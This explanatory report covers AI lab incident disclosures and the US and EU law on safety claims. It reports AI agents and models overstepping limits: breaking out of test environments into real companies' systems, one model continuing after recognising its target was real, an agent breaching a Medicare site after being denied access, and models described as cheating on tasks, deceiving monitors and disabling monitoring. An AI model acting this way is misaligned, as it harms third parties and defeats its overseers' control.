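OpenAI concluded that the mistake had probably done little damage, and gave an early draft of its post to Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI had shown that seeing the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores. It had also found that its measure of how well the reasoning reveals a model's behaviour stayed fairly constant through the affected training. The reviewer thought this evidence removed about 80% of the worry the mistake had caused.

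OpenAI's two measures could still miss a rare effect. Suppose 0.1% of the affected attempts mention a wish for power, and the grader lowers the score only for those. Training could then suppress such mentions while barely changing either measure. Redwood Research gave about a 3% chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind. OpenAI's staff thought the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

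The review gives the share of all attempts involved as 1.5 in 10,000, but 0.1% of 1.5% is 1.5 in 100,000, so it overstates the pressure on the model tenfold. The scenario is still possible, because there is so much training that even a tiny share of it can be a lot. OpenAI knows the total amount of training but regards the figure as commercially sensitive.

OpenAI also described experiments in which grading the reasoning had not changed it. All but one used more affected samples than any released model had. The reviewer found this evidence compelling for the properties OpenAI had tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but rare admissions of bad goals might respond differently to grading.

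Readers who trust OpenAI enough to assume that the missing facts are favourable will find the post very reasonable, but the reviewer wrote that it is "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who suspects OpenAI of selecting its evidence. OpenAI did add answers to the most important questions before publishing, which is a good reason to show such a post to a critic first.

The mistake also undermined an outside claim about OpenAI. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post about the same error at Anthropic, had praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in avoiding it. The post's writers did not know at the time that OpenAI had made the error too, and it seems OpenAI did not know either.

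### Sealed tests that were open to the internet

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar, and a week after that it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

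Anthropic tested its models by giving them invented targets to break into. It told them that everything was a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that ran the environments. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had reached the internet and then broken into real systems. The incidents affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April.

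In the worst incident Anthropic reported, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Anthropic tried to contact all three organisations on July 27. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything.

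Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that people had set up the tests wrongly and the models mostly did as they were told. That is fair for much of what happened, but less so for Opus 4.7. It recognised that the system was real in all four of its runs but didn't stop in any of them. An internal research model did stop once it had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic noted that the pattern was consistent with newer models behaving better, but warned against concluding much from three incidents.

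The post's main weakness is that it doesn't identify any published test result or description that Anthropic now considers wrong, even though a model with internet access might have found help it wasn't supposed to have during the test. Anthropic also makes a new claim, that the safeguards on its public models "would have blocked" the behaviour. The models in these tests ran without those safeguards, and Anthropic doesn't report repeating the runs with them on.

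Greg Casar, a Democrat in the US House of Representatives, had questioned Anthropic about the incidents. In a follow-up letter, his office wrote that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems "would ever have caught these incidents". Anthropic calls its search "proactive", which is true in that no victim had complained. But it began the search because a competitor had admitted to a similar failure, and by then the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months. The company has since promised to monitor its test transcripts continuously and check its vendors more strictly.

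### The Medicare portal

OpenAI also searched its own records after the Hugging Face incident. It found that on June 18 an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards, had retrieved non-public files by breaking into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent had been researching medical spending, and the site had denied it access to some information.

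OpenAI found the breach on August 11, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, and told the Australian government on September 10. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and texts released to parliament. OpenAI emailed an address the public uses to report security weaknesses. Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, saw the email almost 36 hours later and spent the following days checking whether the weakness was real. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

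The email covered several points a disclosure needs. OpenAI described what the agent had reached, wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information, and offered to brief the agency. But it called the matter a "security vulnerability", and the staff who read the email handled it as one. They would probably have acted faster if the subject line had been "Our AI agent broke into your website on June 18".

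Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and objected to the use of a public mailbox. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The government caused some of the delay, since two weeks passed between the email and the announcement. During that time, its staff worried that OpenAI would go public before they were ready.

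OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On October 6, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

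Kwon's new rule seems right for the people affected, who can fix a vulnerability or preserve their logs without knowing everything that happened. But early notices will sometimes be wrong. When Albanese announced the breach, he mentioned three other websites, and Marles said that the agents' contact with them appeared "entirely normal". By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five Australian government sites, including the Medicare portal, and that some of it was not public. In a first notice, a company should therefore state what it has not yet checked and when it will write again.

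OpenAI told an Australian inquiry that it now notifies affected parties immediately. It is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The company was spending more than $500,000 a day on such reviews and had informed over 100 organisations worldwide.

### How long each disclosure took

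An older case shows that disclosure can be fast when the public has already seen the problem. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered its users. Complaints spread over the weekend, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. In a longer account on May 2, it admitted that some of its expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, which users could not have learned from anyone else. OpenAI had gone ahead because its standard tests and a user trial looked good and it had no specific test for flattery. It called this the wrong decision and promised to treat such concerns as grounds for blocking a launch.

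| Case | Event | Discovery | Disclosure | Event to discovery | Discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's filters off for contractors | From May 2025 | About April 2026, when the gap ended | August 14, 2026 | About 11 months | About 4 months |
| OpenAI's graders saw reasoning | During training of GPT-5.4 and other models | No date in Redwood Research's review | Spring 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
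| Anthropic's tests open to the internet | From April 2026 | July 24, 2026 | July 27 to the organisations, July 30 to the public | About 3 months | 3 days, then 6 |
| OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal | June 18, 2026 | August 11, 2026 | September 10 to the agency, September 24 to the public | 54 days | 30 days, then 44 |
| OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update | April 25, 2025 | April 27, 2025 | April 29, 2025 | 2 days | 2 days |

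The time from event to discovery mostly reflects how well a company monitors its systems, while the time from discovery to disclosure is more of a choice. Albanese complained about an 84-day delay, but OpenAI did not know about the breach for the first 54 days. Critics can fairly blame it for poor monitoring in that period, but for silence only in the last 30 days.

Anthropic disclosed the internet incidents in six days but took about four months to disclose the contractor failure. The internet incidents had identifiable victims who needed to act. Nobody outside was waiting to hear about the contractors, and searching 133 million exchanges takes time, but Anthropic also seems to have held the news for its next scheduled Risk Report. OpenAI has admitted to similar delays, often waiting until it could combine several cases in one report or add them to a system card, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI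 reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Readers who relied on the contractor filters, or on February's "very low" assessment, kept doing so until Anthropic disclosed the failure.

### Whether publicity punishes candour

Some people worry that harsh coverage of these disclosures teaches companies to keep quiet. They can point to the post that applauded OpenAI and criticised Anthropic, which had disclosed that it exposed its models' reasoning in 8% of training episodes for several models. The post made Anthropic look worse than OpenAI, which had made the same mistake but not yet reported it.

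Disclosure also has benefits that go to others rather than to the company that discloses. OpenAI's report on Hugging Face led Anthropic to find three incidents of its own within three days of the report's publication. Anthropic says it publishes its own failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi was moderately positive overall about the August report, because he would have expected mistakes at least as bad and would not have expected the company to reveal them all. His view depended on Anthropic not "silently omitting the worst of it".

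A simple model shows how strong the temptation to stay quiet can be. Suppose a company loses an amount P, in customers, fines and bad press, when it reports a failure itself, and a larger amount L when somebody else exposes it. If the chance of exposure is q, a company that considers only its own interest will report the failure when

P < q × L

If q, the chance of being found out, is 10%, a company is better off confessing only if exposure would hurt it more than ten times as much as confessing. For failures like these, q may be even lower. Neither of the organisations that Anthropic reached had detected its models, and Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email.

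Critics can lower P by treating a prompt, complete report better than a late one, without excusing the failure. Casar's complaint that the problem went three months without detection is about Anthropic's monitoring, and it would be just as valid if the company had said nothing. Official inquiries aren't always a penalty for disclosure, either. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported the confirmation of a federal investigation on September 30, but officials say it began before the July disclosures, according to *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026).

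Others see selective disclosure as a form of publicity, since a company that chooses which failures to reveal can look candid with little risk. OpenAI is a strong example. Earlier in 2026 a large group of its agents had taken over a German wiki site, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Nolan (2026) noted in Fortune that employees had reportedly known about the takeover for weeks and that it closely resembled the later attack on Hugging Face. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents* quotes the company's reply that it had considered the wiki incident "similar to the ones we'd shared".

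On September 16, nine days after Nolan's article, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports on six incidents. Any employee can now propose an incident for publication, and technical staff decide. OpenAI gives priority to new mechanisms, changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). These criteria suit researchers better than customers, because researchers learn little from another example of a known problem, while customers are most likely to be affected by a failure that keeps happening. The wiki incident might still have stayed private under these criteria.

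OpenAI warned that its six incident reports were not a full account and did not reflect the full range or severity of the incidents its framework covers, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. The discovery dates listed in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* run from May 25 to August 9, so OpenAI disclosed the listed cases 38 to 114 days after discovering them.

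Financial Express linked the reports to OpenAI's planned sale of shares to the public, but offered no evidence that this was the motive. There is some evidence that OpenAI dislikes appearing to boast. According to thezvi, when OpenAI described an internal model it had taken offline for bad behavior, it kept the report off its official account because it worried that people would see the report as self-promotional hype.

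A company can still promote itself in a disclosure. Anthropic ended its account of the three incidents by listing how they differed from OpenAI's, including that its newest model had stopped by itself. The comparison is relevant, but it needs as much checking as any launch claim, particularly since it rests on one run of one unreleased model.

Selective disclosure is a harder charge for a company to answer than late disclosure, because readers can't see what was left out. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it review a draft of the August report's section on misalignment. The review called the section largely faithful, but one of its criticisms was that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave. It suggested that Anthropic could have published a version without the sensitive details.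 Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair, but kept the incident out.

A company could reduce this doubt by deciding in advance which kinds of failure it will always publish, and by reporting how many failures it withholds at each level of severity. An evaluator with access to the internal list could then confirm those numbers without revealing the incidents.

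## What the law requires of safety claims

Two kinds of law apply to launch claims in the United States, and a claim can comply with one while breaking the other. A few new statutes cover what the developers of the largest models say about catastrophic risk. Much older consumer law covers almost any factual claim a company makes to sell a product.

### California's ban on misleading statements

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), forbids any developer of a frontier model to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk its models pose or how it manages that risk. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, and they may not mislead anyone about their "implementation of, or compliance with" it.

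A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion of property. It must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The law therefore covers a claim that a filter stops people from getting help with nerve agents, but not most of what OpenAI promised about ChatGPT for Teens.

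The act excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form, but only if the source is "other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. The exclusion would therefore give little support to Anthropic's defence in June that weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Anthropic could still argue that the potential harm was far too small to be catastrophic.

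There is an exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A company has to meet both conditions. Someone who copies a figure from the wrong row of a spreadsheet has acted in good faith, but whether the company acted reasonably may depend on whether anyone checked the figure before publication. It helps to record who checked each figure and against which test report.

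Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that breaks the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk can't be fined under it. Amendments added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to California State Assembly committee staff. For any company large enough to be fined, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

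### The report due at launch

A large developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must include routine details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps the company took to follow its framework. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

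If a large developer released a frontier model today and its model card later, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would break the law unless it published the required summaries elsewhere in time. OpenAI also could not skip a report, as it did for GPT-4.1, just by saying that the model is not a frontier model. In California, whether a model counts as a frontier model now depends on how much computing was used to train it, including the computing used for any earlier model it builds on.

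A company may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. If it makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification, even if it calls the change a "clarification".

SB 53 has no comparable rule for launch claims that turn out to be wrong. The act does not expressly require a company to correct an error it discovers, though a company that then repeated the claim would struggle to argue that it had acted in good faith.

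Separate rules will apply to claims of outside approval. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on independent AI audits in September 2026. One creates a framework for the audits, and the other creates a state registry of auditors with standards for their independence.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that discourages states from regulating AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) described the order as a threat to SB 53. But SB 53 gives way only where federal law overrides it, and the order can't do that by itself because it is not an act of Congress.

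### Two complaints about OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 several times. Its first complaint, in February, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the company had not put in place. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called this a misreading but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

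The September complaint is harder to answer. In May OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law, and committed in it to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of the system cards for the company's major releases since then contains the tiers.

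OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It explained that it assesses models under its older Preparedness Framework, and that the newer document shows how those practices fit the legal requirements. That may be an adequate answer for cyberattacks and weapons, which both frameworks cover. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, one of the dangers SB 53 defines as catastrophic. If OpenAI didn't make that assessment, it seems to have broken its own framework. If it did, the launch report should have summarised the result. OpenAI's best defence is probably that the alignment tests in its system cards count as that assessment.

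These are a watchdog's allegations, and only the attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue over them under the act. When he sued OpenAI in November, he relied on two older areas of law.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing changes with the legislature that brought it close to California's SB 53. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. New York's attorney general will be able to sue over missing reports and false statements, seeking up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A company that launches a model in December 2026 should check before January whether it could defend any claim that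 will still be on its website then.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, though models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026. All providers must keep technical documentation and pass information to the companies that build on their models. The Act presumes that the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations (a tenth of California's threshold), pose "systemic risk". Their providers must also test them, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Most of this information goes to regulators and business customers, not to the public. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading information in answer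 to a formal request. If a company advertises a lower failure rate in Europe than it reports to the Commission, its report is evidence against the advertised claim.

### Consumer law: evidence before the claim

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. It treats a factual claim in an advertisement as implying that the company has a reasonable basis for it. The company must have this supporting evidence, called substantiation, before it makes the claim. Later results may persuade the FTC not to pursue a case, but the claim was still unsubstantiated when the company made it.

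The amount of evidence a company needs depends on the claim. In a 1984 policy statement, the FTC listed the factors it weighs, including the consequences if the claim is false, the cost of gathering evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would think reasonable. If a claim mentions specific evidence, as in "independent tests show", the company must have at least that evidence.

The law usually doesn't require evidence for vague praise, such as "a model you'll love," because nobody can measure it. But somebody could check a comparison such as "our most robust model to date," so it is safer for a company to run the comparison before making the claim.

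The two bodies of law treat the four kinds of faulty claim differently. The table uses a hypothetical example in which a large developer has claimed its filter blocks 99% of requests for help with biological weapons.

| What is wrong | Under SB 53 | Under FTC law |
|---|---|---|
| The figure was false from the start | A violation if material, unless the company acted in good faith and reasonably | Deceptive if it matters to customers; good faith is no defence |
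| The figure was true, but nobody had tested this version of the filter | Probably no violation, unless the wording implied a test | Deceptive, because the company had no reasonable basis |
| The figure was true at launch but has gone out of date | No express duty to correct; repeating it knowingly is risky | The company needs current evidence for as long as it keeps advertising the figure |
| The system card is accurate but the headline is too broad | Possibly "misleading" | Deceptive if reasonable customers would believe the broader claim; a caveat in another document rarely helps |

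Consumer law is therefore the stricter of the two for ordinary overstatement, and it applies to companies of any size. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order, and each violation of that order can cost the company more than $50,000.

### Workado, Evolv and Pieces

Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose writing, where random guessing would average 50%. According to the complaint, Workado told customers that the tool was developed on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but its model had been trained to work well only on academic text. A company would make the same mistake if it tested a safety filter only in English and advertised it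 for every language.

Under the final order, approved in August 2025, Workado may not advertise the tool's accuracy without competent and reliable evidence, which it must keep. It must also send the FTC compliance reports for several years, and it had to email eligible customers about the settlement. The email reaches people who relied on the advertised accuracy figure, which a changelog rarely does.

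Evolv Technologies sells AI-powered weapons scanners, many of them to schools. It claimed that they would detect weapons while ignoring harmless personal items. In a November 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that the scanners flagged harmless objects such as laptops, and that in October 2022 a student brought a seven-inch knife past a school's scanner and stabbed another student. The settlement bars unsupported claims about what the scanners detect, how many false alarms they raise and how they compare with metal detectors. Evolv also had to tell certain schools that they could cancel their contracts.

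A third FTC case involved a claim more like those companies make about jailbreaks. IntelliVision had advertised that nobody could fool its facial recognition software with a photo or video of someone else's face. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this, and the settlement required it to have competent and reliable testing before making any such claim again. No finite test can support a claim that software "can't be tricked", because the claim covers every possible attacker.

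States enforce similar laws of their own. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells AI that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. To support that figure at the usual 95% confidence, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors, by the statistical rule of three. Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the rate was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied any violation.

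The September 2024 settlement imposed no fine. For five years, if Pieces advertises such a measurement, it must explain what the measurement means and how the company calculated it, or have an independent auditor substantiate it. It must also tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. The settlement did not specify a correct error rate. The original claim counted only "severe" errors, and without a definition of that word, a hospital couldn't tell which errors the company had left out.

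All four companies settled, so no court found that they had deceived anyone. But the orders show that regulators ask companies to have evidence before making a claim, define their terms next to the number, and notify customers directly.

### The FTC investigation and the eight states

The FTC is now investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others. On October 14, 2026, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites an Axios report that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, and will send demands to third parties later. The agency can then compare the companies' public statements with test results that outsiders have never seen. Keith noted that when the agency confirmed the investigation two weeks earlier, it did not say whether it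 had found any violation.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on the same day, each in its own courts. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) summarises the complaints as alleging that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as a safe product although its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger. The states say the chatbot has given dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and coached users to harm themselves or others.

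Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that the states suing OpenAI want civil penalties and an end to what they call misleading safety claims. Some of their demands go far beyond advertising. Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), based on a Reuters story, says they also want to ban OpenAI from developing AI that can improve itself unless the company can ensure that the AI is aligned with human values.

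McLaughlin (2026) reports in *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice* that OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading, age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that "no system can be perfect". The company listed parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model protections, and said it would keep working with experts to add more. "Industry-leading" is a new comparative claim, and it would be easier to defend if OpenAI also cited a test of its competitors.

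The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT harmed people and that OpenAI misled them, and these accusations need different proof. A terrible conversation with ChatGPT supports the claim that OpenAI misled people only if it contradicts something OpenAI told the public or reveals something OpenAI should have disclosed. A general admission that no system is perfect doesn't excuse a specific false statement, but it makes it harder to argue that OpenAI promised perfect safety.

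Product pages can matter as much as launch posts in these cases. In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens with the words "Not so" and a footnote citing OpenAI's web page on parental controls.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. He alleges that the company's statements about the safety of its development and testing violated California's Unfair Competition Law, and that its testing was a public nuisance. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the complaint as saying OpenAI had in fact built models that "cheat on tasks" and deceive their monitors.

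According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The gap doesn't by itself prove deception. OpenAI had warned in September that its published incident reports were not a full account, and not all of the 80 were confirmed cyberattacks (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). The case for deception is stronger if the unpublished incidents contradict specific statements OpenAI made about its safeguards.

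OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out one company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He called OpenAI's response to the attack "extensive and transparent" and said the company had cooperated with Bonta's office, but the office told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). No court has ruled on these claims.

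The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, along with any profits from the alleged misconduct. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000 in penalties. But California courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 communications. For a company whose safety page has millions of readers, how a court counts violations could affect the total more than the penalty per violation does.

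### Whether liability teaches companies to say less

Some people worry that these laws will lead companies to publish less, because a company can't be sued for a misleading claim it never made. The California case is their best example. SB 53's reporting rules did not cover the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), but OpenAI disclosed it anyway. Less than four months later the state sued, and its complaint cited OpenAI's later reports about agents that had disabled monitoring and models that were becoming harder to supervise. A lawyer at another company could reasonably advise against writing such reports.

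Saying less would also have been legally risky for OpenAI, since Bonta also accuses it of a "lack of transparency". But the state can make that accusation only if it knows there was something to disclose.

The duty to publish launch reports addresses much of the worry. Failing to publish a report carries the same maximum penalty as publishing a false statement in one, so a large developer gains nothing by skipping it. But the developer can still shorten the report, because the act requires only summaries. A company that now publishes hundreds of pages could probably fit everything required into a few. The tests most likely to disappear are those the law doesn't require, such as tests of flattery or of advice to teenagers.

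SB 53 also rewards vagueness in companies' frameworks. It requires companies to follow their frameworks but, as the Midas Project's founder told Forlini, lets them choose what the rules are. OpenAI's precise promise to assign risk tiers has exposed it to a complaint that it would have avoided by promising only to "consider relevant risks."

Whistleblower protection makes it more likely that someone will reveal what a company hides. SB 53 bars a developer from punishing an employee responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents who reports a suspected violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or the right people inside the company. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the violation happened. A tester who sees an announcement contradict the test results on biological weapons could therefore report it. If the company then fires the tester and the case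 goes to court, the tester must show that the report probably contributed to the firing. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the tester anyway.

In the simple model of disclosure, a company with a 10% chance of exposure is better off confessing only if exposure would harm it more than ten times as much as confessing would. If protected employees raised that chance to 40%, the threshold would fall to two and a half times.

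Legislators removed contractors, who do a good deal of safety testing, from the protection. It also doesn't cover going to the press or posting on X, which is how Robinson and Coxon gave their warnings. A writer on the communications team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact.

Consumer law does not require companies to publish their test results. Workado could have complied with the order against it by advertising no accuracy figure, and an AI company can likewise say nothing about its jailbreak tests. Customers lose little when a company drops an unsupported figure, but they lose useful information if it also drops a well-supported one. Lawyers should therefore advise companies to try narrowing a claim before deleting it. A sentence that gives the number of testers, the time they had and what they failed to do is much easier to defend than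 "resistant to universal jailbreaks", and gives customers more information.

The worry about silence is most justified for voluntary reports of failures. As a partial remedy, OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, so that developers would have to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. If the law also required every developer to report such conduct, the first company to admit it would no longer be at a disadvantage. SB 53 already keeps incident reports to the state out of public records, which makes reporting less damaging to companies, though the public would learn of the incidents only through anonymised annual summaries. California could also reduce the penalty for a company that promptly reports its own failure. The act currently bases the amount only on the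 severity of the violation.
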